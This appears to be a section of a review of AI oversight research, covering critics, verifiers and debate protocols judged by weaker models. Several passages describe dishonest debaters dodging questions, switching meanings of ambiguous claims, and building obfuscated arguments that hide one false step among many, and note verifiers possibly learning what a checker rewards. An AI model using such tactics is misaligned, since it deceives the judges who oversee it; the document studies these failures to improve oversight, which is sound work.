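One reason is that some of these shortcuts are good evidence for the answer. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so if the primality tests and the multiplication are right, the answer must be too. Another model answered from memory that a hanging elastic rope forms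 a parabola and added a two-line justification, which gives a judge much weaker evidence.

### Why the rate depends on the task

A final answer often contains much less information than the argument for it, so many different arguments can lead to the same answer. A count is still right if two errors cancel, and a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck half the time. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but in only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark. They suggest the rates differ because whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they don't claim to have shown this.

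When the task is to prove a given theorem, a flaw that breaks the argument makes the submission wrong even if the theorem is true, because a proof has no final answer separate from its argument.

Proofs can have repairable flaws, and graders treat these leniently. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) counts a proof as correct if it has a small, easily fixed calculation mistake, but not if it leaves out long stretches of algebra. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, gives 0.9 out of 1 for an oversight in presentation and 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure. A judge can't apply either scheme just by confirming that a flaw exists.

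The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning can vary widely between models on the same coding task. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), experts examined models' explanations of what short programs would output. They found flawed reasoning behind 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct predictions, 50.0% of Mistral's and 10.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's, but almost none of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A judge who used Llama's rate to assess GPT-5.2 would badly underestimate how strongly a confirmed flaw suggests that the answer is wrong.

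### Testing whether the critic found the actual flaw

Most oversight experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, so a judge who rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary error gets the same score as one who found the real error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets that let researchers tell the two cases apart.

| Dataset | Questions | Source of the flaws | What the annotators recorded |
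|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 in mathematics, science and finance | Errors that GPT-4 put into expert solutions | The faulty step and an explanation |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 in science | GPT-4 drafts, most of which experts revised to fool non-experts | The first faulty step |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 from medical exams | GPT-4's own mistakes | Clinicians' descriptions of what was wrong |
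| CELS | 113 on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language | Arguments that GPT models wrote for two opposing answers | Problems in each sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Arguments that GPT-4 wrote for and against each program | Problems in each argument |

Researchers can ask a model whether a solution is sound, then compare the error it names with the one the experts described. In CELS they can also compare flaws in arguments for right and wrong answers, because reviewers checked both sides sentence by sentence. A sentence counts as flawed only if at least two reviewers objected to it.

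In Python650, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that correctly said whether a program worked. Recchia and colleagues left these out of their main analysis but used 314 of them in a separate test. The human expert baseline for identifying the recorded flaw was 26.4% on this test, compared with 59.6% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and models often miss subtle errors when the conclusion is right. They add that the low agreement between experts may also mean the task is ambiguous, since two people can point to different real problems in the same argument.

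If critics do miss more flaws in right answers than in wrong ones, a flaw they find is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than it would be if they found every flaw. About half of the arguments for right verdicts in Python650 were flawed. If 30% of verdicts were wrong and a critic found every flaw, a confirmed flaw would raise the chance of a wrong verdict to about 46%. With the experts' detection rates, it would raise the chance to about 66%. The gap in detection rates was smaller in the physics experiment, where the eight models on average flagged roughly 65% of wrong answers and 52% of flawed right ones.

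## Checking whether a reported flaw is real and whether it matters

The calculations in the previous section start from a flaw the judge has already confirmed. In practice, the judge starts with a critic's claim and has to check whether it is true before asking what it means for the answer.

### A procedure for a single critique

A judge can handle one critique in five steps:

1. Find the step the critic attacks, in the generator's own words.
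2. Test the critic's claim without relying on either side's account.
3. If the claim is true, work out what else in the argument depends on that step.
4. Replace the faulty step with a correct one, if possible, and carry the change through.
5. Decide on the answer.

The table applies these steps to three of the prime-counting cases. In each, the generator's answer is 8.

| | (b) "9 is not even" | (c) "9 is not prime" | (e) "17 is not prime" |
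|---|---|---|---|
| Step attacked | The reason for leaving out 9 | 9 on the list | 17 on the list |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | Yes, 9 = 3 × 3 | No, neither 2 nor 3 divides 17 |
| What depends on the step | Leaving out 9 | The total | |
| Repair | "9 is 3 × 3" | Remove 9, leaving seven numbers | |
| Result | 8 survives the objection | The argument no longer supports 8 | 8 survives the objection |

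Case (e) ends at the second step. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 4.1 for 17, so dividing by 2 and 3 is enough to show that 17 is prime. Case (b) takes a little longer, but the repair leaves the list unchanged. Case (d) goes through the same steps, but the answer is still wrong at the end.

In case (c), the repaired argument supports 7, and only a recount would show whether that is right. Letting the generator point out the missing 13 takes less work, because the judge can check that one claim and take the rest of the count on trust. If there is no reply and no time to recount, the judge has learned only that the argument doesn't support the answer.

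A yes-or-no verdict can't express that. *$V_1$* (2026) has models grade their own solutions from 1 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), with 5 for uncertain cases, so a judge in case (c) could give a 5. Under its instructions, the grader should rate only the final answer and use the reasoning only to assess whether that answer is trustworthy.

Judges can easily skip the first step, which is checking whether the reported flaw is real. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the task was an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires a model to infer a rule from example grids and produce an exact output grid. The critic worked out the right rule but misread the generator's grid, reporting a 7 where there was a 6. It repeated the claim after the generator quoted the row. A judge could have dismissed the objection by looking at the grid.

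The second step is harder when the claim comes with a long demonstration. In another transcript, a critic traced a correct program by hand and concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3. The critic had left out an instruction that lowers a counter at the end of each loop. A judge has to run the program or trace it again to find the mistake.

For programming problems, Elasky and colleagues told the judge to reject a program only after tracing a specific input to a wrong output, and to accept one only after tracing at least one non-trivial example. A general worry about the program's structure was not enough to reject it. The equivalent in case (e) would be to require the critic to name a number that divides 17.

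This standard works well for code because a program that gives a wrong output on a valid input is incorrect, however good the rest of it is. One failing test shows both that the flaw is real and that it matters. But a false step in a written argument may not affect the conclusion, so the judge also needs the third and fourth steps.

Even for code, a test is reliable only if it matches the specification. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and their mostly automated process found problems in 646. One task described a date range that includes both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should count as 10 days, but its test expected 9. A critic could truthfully say that a program returning 10 fails the test, even though the program follows the task description.

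A critic can also describe a real flaw inaccurately. In one debate, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero, but wrongly said that it printed 0. It printed 4, and the right output was 1. The judge should have corrected the detail and kept the objection. Instead, it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

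For the third step, the judge needs to know which claims the answer rests on. In a pilot debate on a mathematics problem, the generator's whole solution depended on its assumption that a straight-line sequence gave the largest possible value. The critic accepted the assumption and checked the arithmetic. The final answer happened to be right. Elasky and colleagues recommend that critics state which premise would change the verdict. The judge could then start with that premise, but would also have to check whether the verdict depends on it.

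### Grading the critic's report

Researchers who train critics have to grade critiques, and an overall grade can hide whether a reported flaw was invented or merely trivial. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic from OpenAI called CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so graders knew of at least one real flaw in each of these programs.

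The contractors then rated critiques from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did the critique cover all the clear and severe problems?
- Did it catch the known bug?
- Did it contain any hallucinated bugs or nitpicks?
- How helpful was it overall?

A single question here covers both hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, perhaps because both waste a reviewer's time. But a judge has to treat them differently, because a hallucinated bug fails the second step of the procedure, while a nitpick passes that step and fails the third or fourth because it is unimportant. A combined rating can't show whether a critic needs to become more truthful or better at judging importance.

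Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. Those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. However, CriticGPT produced many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than they did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them, they wrote more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, with fewer spurious comments than CriticGPT did alone.

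McAleese and colleagues could adjust how much CriticGPT reported. For each program they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

The reward model is a second model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. A higher length modifier favours critiques with more comments, which catch more bugs but also include more false or trivial comments. If each comment had an independent 10% chance of being spurious, 19% of critiques with two comments and 41% of those with five would contain at least one spurious comment. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding spurious comments would produce the best models when used in training.

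They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The critic probably found overlooked errors, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a contractor who read a persuasive but false critique could have marked a good answer down.

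### Checking the critic with a second model

A critic can give the right grade for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier, a model that lists the issues in a mathematical proof and then scores it. The verifier is meant to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

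They first rewarded the verifier for matching the experts' score. If the experts gave a proof s and the verifier gave it s′, the score reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose experts score a proof 0.5 because of a small slip in its third line. A verifier that misses the slip, invents an error in the seventh line and also scores the proof 0.5 earns the full reward of 1.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the verifier's report. This model asks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score, and gives the report a quality score, R_meta. The verifier's reward became

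R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, the invented error in the seventh line now earns nothing if the second model gives the report 0. The question about the score also covers importance. A verifier that finds the real slip but calls it fatal loses half of R_score, and the second model can mark it down again for a score that the slip doesn't justify.

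With the second check, the average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. So a critic's reasons can improve without its verdicts becoming more accurate. But the second model produced both the quality scores and part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning which reports the second model scores highly. Ratings from experts who did not help train either model would be stronger evidence.

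The second check also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier several times on each proof and had the second model assess each report of an issue several times. A report counted only if most of these assessments confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score given in any report if enough confirmed reports gave that score, and it received 1 if no report was confirmed. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

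*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics. It uses a similar prompt to check whether each reported defect exists, whether the verifier analysed it accurately and whether the score fits the defects found. The recipe uses this check only to make training examples, so the finished system does not run it when assessing a proof.

### Rejecting a proof for any reported error

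Some systems avoid weighing individual reports by running several checks and rejecting a proof if it fails any of them. The number of correct proofs this policy rejects depends on how strict each check is.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians assess 888 model-written, university-level proofs. The mathematicians separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or extra justification. They read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error.

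GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or harmless notation as a substantive error. So nearly all its false rejections came from misjudging the importance of what it found rather than inventing flaws. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, wrongly rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

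Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when they also required its reasons to match the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections were therefore based on wrong or incomplete reasons.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. That is a good tradeoff if false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

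The loss was small, evidently because the runs tended to make the same mistakes on the same proofs. If their mistakes had been independent and each run had accepted a valid proof 81.4% of the time, only about 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight. The overlap meant that fewer valid proofs were rejected, but also that the other runs were likely to miss a flaw that the first run had missed.

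*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found the same dependence when models compared pairs of answers. A small Qwen model chose the better answer 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. A judge that is unsure about a critic's claim will therefore learn little from asking the same model again, but it can get new evidence by running the program or dividing by another number.

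Strict checking does less harm when the generator can try again. In their most compute-intensive searches, Shao and colleagues revised proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its checks. If a check rejects a proof over a repairable slip, the generator can fix the slip in the next round, and only computing time is lost. But if the first rejection is final, a strict check can wrongly reject a proof over a harmless slip.

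### When a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts

A critic's report is useful only if it leads the judge to a better verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on 976 programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The generator wrote an answer, and the critic chose whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted or rejected the answer. In consultancy, the protocol used for comparison, the generator argued alone. The judge could always see the whole problem and the answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

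The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong answers. Let A be the number of right answers the judge accepts, D the number of wrong answers it rejects, B its false acceptances and C its false rejections. Then:

- F1 for right answers = 2A / (2A + B + C)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2D / (2D + B + C)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 65 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

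The table compares consultancy with debate and reports false acceptances as a share of all verdicts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False acceptances | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
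| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. The gains don't depend on the choice of macro-F1, because the share of wrong verdicts also fell by about 7 points for the larger Qwen pair and 11 points for the Gemini and Opus pairs. False rejections hardly changed, so the judges weren't simply rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were correct. With the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of the generator's answers were wrong. The judge accepted roughly six in ten of those after consultancy, and one in three after debate.

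Part of this improvement comes from how misleading consultancy is. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, without arguments, 16.0% of its verdicts were false acceptances and 21.0% were false rejections. In that pairing, adding the critic's opening statement mainly stopped the judge from rejecting right answers. False rejections fell to 0.8%, while false acceptances rose to 19.2%.

#### What the successful pairings had in common

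Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees the answer alone, and if the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge did much less checking when given a critique.

Debate can fail even when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Every debater model in the study was better at judging answers than at solving the problems, including the models in pairings where debate failed.

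One successful code debate shows how a judge can usefully check a critique. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for a tree with n nodes is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again and built a three-node test that neither debater had tried. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected anything lower.

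On the puzzles, judges who accepted wrong answers nearly always adopted the generator's rule and checked the answer against it, without checking whether the rule itself fit the examples. The second step of the procedure guards against this by having the judge test the claim without relying on the generator's account.

Critics agreed with a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. They disagreed with a right answer in 3% to 11% of code cases but less than 2% of puzzle cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is easy to make a false program trace plausible to a judge who can't run the program, whereas a false puzzle rule has to fit several examples at once.

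The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairings. The conditions held or failed together in all five, so the results can't show whether one alone would be enough. The figures for checking come from a single AI reviewer, and no human has verified them.

#### How much depends on the judge's instructions

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence, trace the program and require a failing input before rejecting the program. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate. This reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. With a stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and not statistically significant.

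One transcript suggests why the stricter instructions hurt. Both debaters correctly agreed that a program was right, but the judge rejected it. The judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, although the preceding line prevented this. A judge told to look for a counterexample may invent one. Removing the instructions isn't a general solution, though. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable.

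#### Rebuttals and harmless flaws

Later speeches made almost no difference to the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For one-off verdicts on tasks like these, a single critique is therefore a shorter substitute for a full debate. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals help during training.

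It also provides little evidence on whether rebuttals help with harmless flaws. On these tasks only the output counts, so correctly reporting that it is wrong always settles the matter, and the generator has no good reply. In case (c), by contrast, the generator's reply supplies the missing 13. Rebuttals are likely to matter more when an objection can be true without making the answer wrong.

In June 2026 the three researchers restated their condition after adding competition mathematics to the study. They now say the judge must be capable enough to check arguments instead of summarising them, and that the capability needed varies with the task. The critic must still be the better classifier. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings they had tested by then. One of the five was the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, but its judge did just as well when it saw the answer with no arguments.

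The researchers also became less sure that the successful judges were checking the critiques. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the researchers now think much of the gain may come from judges going along with a critic who is usually right. Some of the drop could be due to problem difficulty, since critics are wrong more often on hard problems, which judges also find hard. But if judges are mostly following the critic, they will also repeat its mistakes about which flaws matter.

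## Settling a dispute by narrowing it to one objection

Barnes and colleagues designed their debate procedure to end on one small claim that the judge can check. In their earlier free-text debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could keep the discussion away from the weak part of their case. In a debate about melting ice, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of their own.

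Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by choosing how to break the problem down. They could make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer, and the honest debater then spent the debate attacking the opponent's framework. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time and came to doubt that free-text debate would achieve this.

### The procedure

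Each round is a dispute between a claim and an objection to it, and has up to five steps:

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four short claims. A position and its support can take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target one supporting claim or the way the claims fit together.
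3. Each debater cedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A ceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection is prepared to let the debate turn on it.
4. If anyone has challenged an objection, a new round starts on one of the challenged objections. One debater defends the disputed claim and the other defends the objection.
5. If nobody has challenged an objection, or the debate has reached its depth limit (a cap on the number of rounds), the judge arbitrates. The judge can read every round but concentrates on the last, and settles it by the added-objection rule.

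Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. Both debaters have to build a case and attack one, because the team worried that attacking and defending might not be equally hard.

Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose the objection in step 4. To make the test hard, they let the dishonest debater choose. That is possible in an experiment, where the researchers know who is defending the wrong answer, but not when training AI systems on questions nobody can answer.

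### Ceding a harmless flaw or fighting over it

In case (b) of the prime-counting example, the generator correctly says there are 8 primes up to 20 but leaves out 9 "because 9 is even". Suppose the critic has to defend a total of 7 and leaves 19 off its own list. The critic objects that 9 is not even, and the generator objects that 19 is prime. The result depends on how the generator responds to the objection about 9.

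| | Generator cedes | Generator challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's argument | Now says that 9 is not even | Still says that 9 is even |
| What the critic can choose for the next round | Only 19, if the critic challenges that objection | 9, or 19 if the critic challenges that objection |
| What the judge decides | Whether 19 is prime, or whether the total is 8 or 7 | Whether 9 is even |
| Winner | Generator | Critic |

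The generator drops a bad reason by ceding but keeps its answer, and the debate no longer depends on 9. If the critic challenges the objection about 19, the judge only has to check that neither 2 nor 3 divides 19. If the critic cedes, its own list now contains eight primes, so its total of 7 is plainly wrong.

If the generator challenges instead, the critic chooses 9 for the next round. The judge confirms that 9 is odd, and the critic wins the whole debate while defending a wrong total. This rewards the critic for being "a correct stickler on irrelevant points", as the commenter on the OpenAI writeup worried. It is too late for the generator to object that the point is irrelevant, because the judge's question is now about 9. The generator needed to cede the point earlier.

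Let s be the chance that the judge would accept the objection in a final round, and w the chance that the generator wins the debate after ceding it. If the next round would be about this objection, a generator that plays well should therefore cede when w is greater than 1 − s, the chance that the judge would reject it. For "9 is not even", s is close to 1 and w is high, so the generator should cede. For the invented flaw in case (e), "17 is not prime", s is close to 0 and ceding would leave a list of seven primes, so it should challenge.

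Ceding adds the objection to the argument but does not repair the argument. The objection "9 is not even" refutes the generator's reason for leaving out 9 but does not supply the right one, and the rules give the generator no extra turn to say that 9 is 3 times 3. The judge can work out the missing reason for such a small number, but a technical argument might be left with a gap that only an expert could fill.

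Case (c) is even harder, because if the generator concedes that 9 is not prime, it is left with seven primes but a total of 8. It can still win if the critic has committed to a list that also omits 13, because the generator can then object that 13 is prime.

### What a ceded objection tells the judge

When a debate ends because nobody challenged anything, the judge has to decide what to infer from that. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any ceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would probably accept. The team was "pretty sure" that judges should not update this way.

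In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success, so most of its objections may be bad. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if it is more likely to win by challenging than by conceding.

Suppose the judge would accept a certain objection 20% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it and the next round is about it, their chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. If ceding would leave them with an 85% chance, they should cede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. A judge who followed the instructions would then wrongly treat the objection as probably valid.

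The team also can't simply give judges a better number for how much to hold a ceded objection against a debater. The right number depends on how often debaters cede bad objections, which in turn depends on how much judges hold ceding against them. If judges treated ceded objections as damning, debaters would fight over harmless flaws instead of ceding them, and the procedure would lose its main protection against such objections.

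The 10% example also shows why the critic has little reason to be selective. It gains from any objection likely enough to succeed, whether or not the flaw affects the answer. The 250-character limit helps only a little, since it allows more than a dozen objections as short as "9 is not even".

#### Paying to choose the dispute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes later rules under which a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one of them gets the choice at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

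Barnes told Filan that a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can accept losing points several times, because they will win them back when the debate reaches the mistake. A debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. The penalty also discourages debaters from stalling with pointless disputes until the debate ends in a draw. The team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, since a method that usually produced draws would be useless.

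The payments deter critics from raising invented flaws, but not real but harmless ones. A critic who pays for a round to dispute that 17 is prime will lose, while one who disputes a claim that 9 is even will win if the generator defends it.

Another later rule may help more. Under it, each round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round, and a debater can choose this question for the next round. Barnes and Christiano added the rule to deal with arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together. A generator whose output has a harmless flaw could also use it to move the debate from whether 9 is even to whether 8 is still the better answer.

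### Cross-examination and shifting meanings

Narrowing a debate to one short claim also removes the context that showed what the claim meant. A dishonest debater can exploit this by arguing that an ambiguous claim X is true and implies Y. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other, it implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks X, the debater defends the true reading. If the opponent attacks the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the reading that implies Y.

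Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone. But the water would spill over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, and that stays the same. The opponent could try to explain this briefly, but judges did not reliably follow.

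The judge cannot rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too. Ambiguity is often harmless, and it decides the dispute only when the argument depends on a word meaning two things at once.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can put a question to a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it cannot choose whichever meaning suits the current dispute. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice:

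- If the answer is only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over, because the total displacement need not have increased.
- If the answer is both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and the debater picks which answer to show. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. A generator whose argument is sound but loosely worded can settle on one meaning and keep to it, so cross-examination should do it little harm.

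The team also had to adapt cross-examination for people, who can't be copied. In one version, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate also answers the question. A commenter on the OpenAI writeup proposed that a team should lose outright if its two members answer a yes-or-no question differently. The commenter also saw that an opponent could then win on a harmless inconsistency, by asking something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest teammates might well disagree.

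Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination could make the training of AI debaters unstable, and suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater gains if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent cannot, yet the opponent is also a copy of the same model.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But this result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the flaw once the opponent has committed to a meaning, which real debaters may not be able to do.

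### When the critic cannot find the flaw

Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not point to the error.

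She did have the perpetual motion argument, which a judge might have found more convincing. But the procedure is meant to save the judge from comparing whole arguments, and under its rules a wrong argument stands if it is too long or confusing for the opponent to find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few of its many steps are false.

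A dishonest debater can use simple logic to construct an argument for a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

The debater then splits each of these claims in the same way, using new uncertain statements. This gives four claims, only one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

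A critic who knows where the false claim is can lead the judge to it in ten rounds by choosing the right half each time. A critic who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and would have less than a 1% chance of reaching a false claim even if there were eight of them.

The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. The claim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

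### Why "there must be an error somewhere" cannot earn a reward

The judge could try to solve the problem by rewarding a critic for saying that the argument must contain an error, even if the critic can't find it. Barnes and Christiano use a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any factors to show what goes wrong. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has found.

The honest debater runs a test showing that RSA-2048 is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater does not know which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which no one has the computing power to do.

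So the honest debater can only say that one of the two claims must be wrong, because its own proof is right. But the dishonest debater can make the same objection, saying that the honest proof must contain an error nobody can locate. If the judge rewards this objection, a critic can defeat any long argument, even a correct one, without showing a flaw. Ignoring the objection lets a generator win with any wrong argument that is long enough.

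Checking a few steps does not help the judge much, because every step in the honest argument is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one of the dishonest argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Asking the debaters how confident they are in each step does not help much either. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. The judge would have to tell 99.9% from 100% on a subject they don't understand. Barnes and Christiano saw this problem in an honest physics argument. The part they wrote out had about 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%. They estimated that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater.

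#### Whether the critic should have been able to find it

The objection would deserve some weight if the judge knew how hard an error would be to find. Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice, because an error in the proof about the test should be far easier to find than a factor of the number. A strong critic's failure to find an error is therefore evidence that the proof is right, whereas failure to find a factor is little evidence about whether one exists.

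With other questions, the judge may not know this. A commenter suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was built to hide its flaw. The reply was that experts often become suspicious because of experience, such as having found that one approach to a physics problem gets messy, and may be unable to justify the suspicion to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might strike her as fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would not know what a reasonable argument looked like.

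Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for an unsupported statement. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw. This condition holds if the argument is fairly short, or robust enough to fail only when it contains many errors.

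The evidence that obfuscation is a practical problem is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the problem in experiments. They had written and looked over a number of these arguments, and she did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

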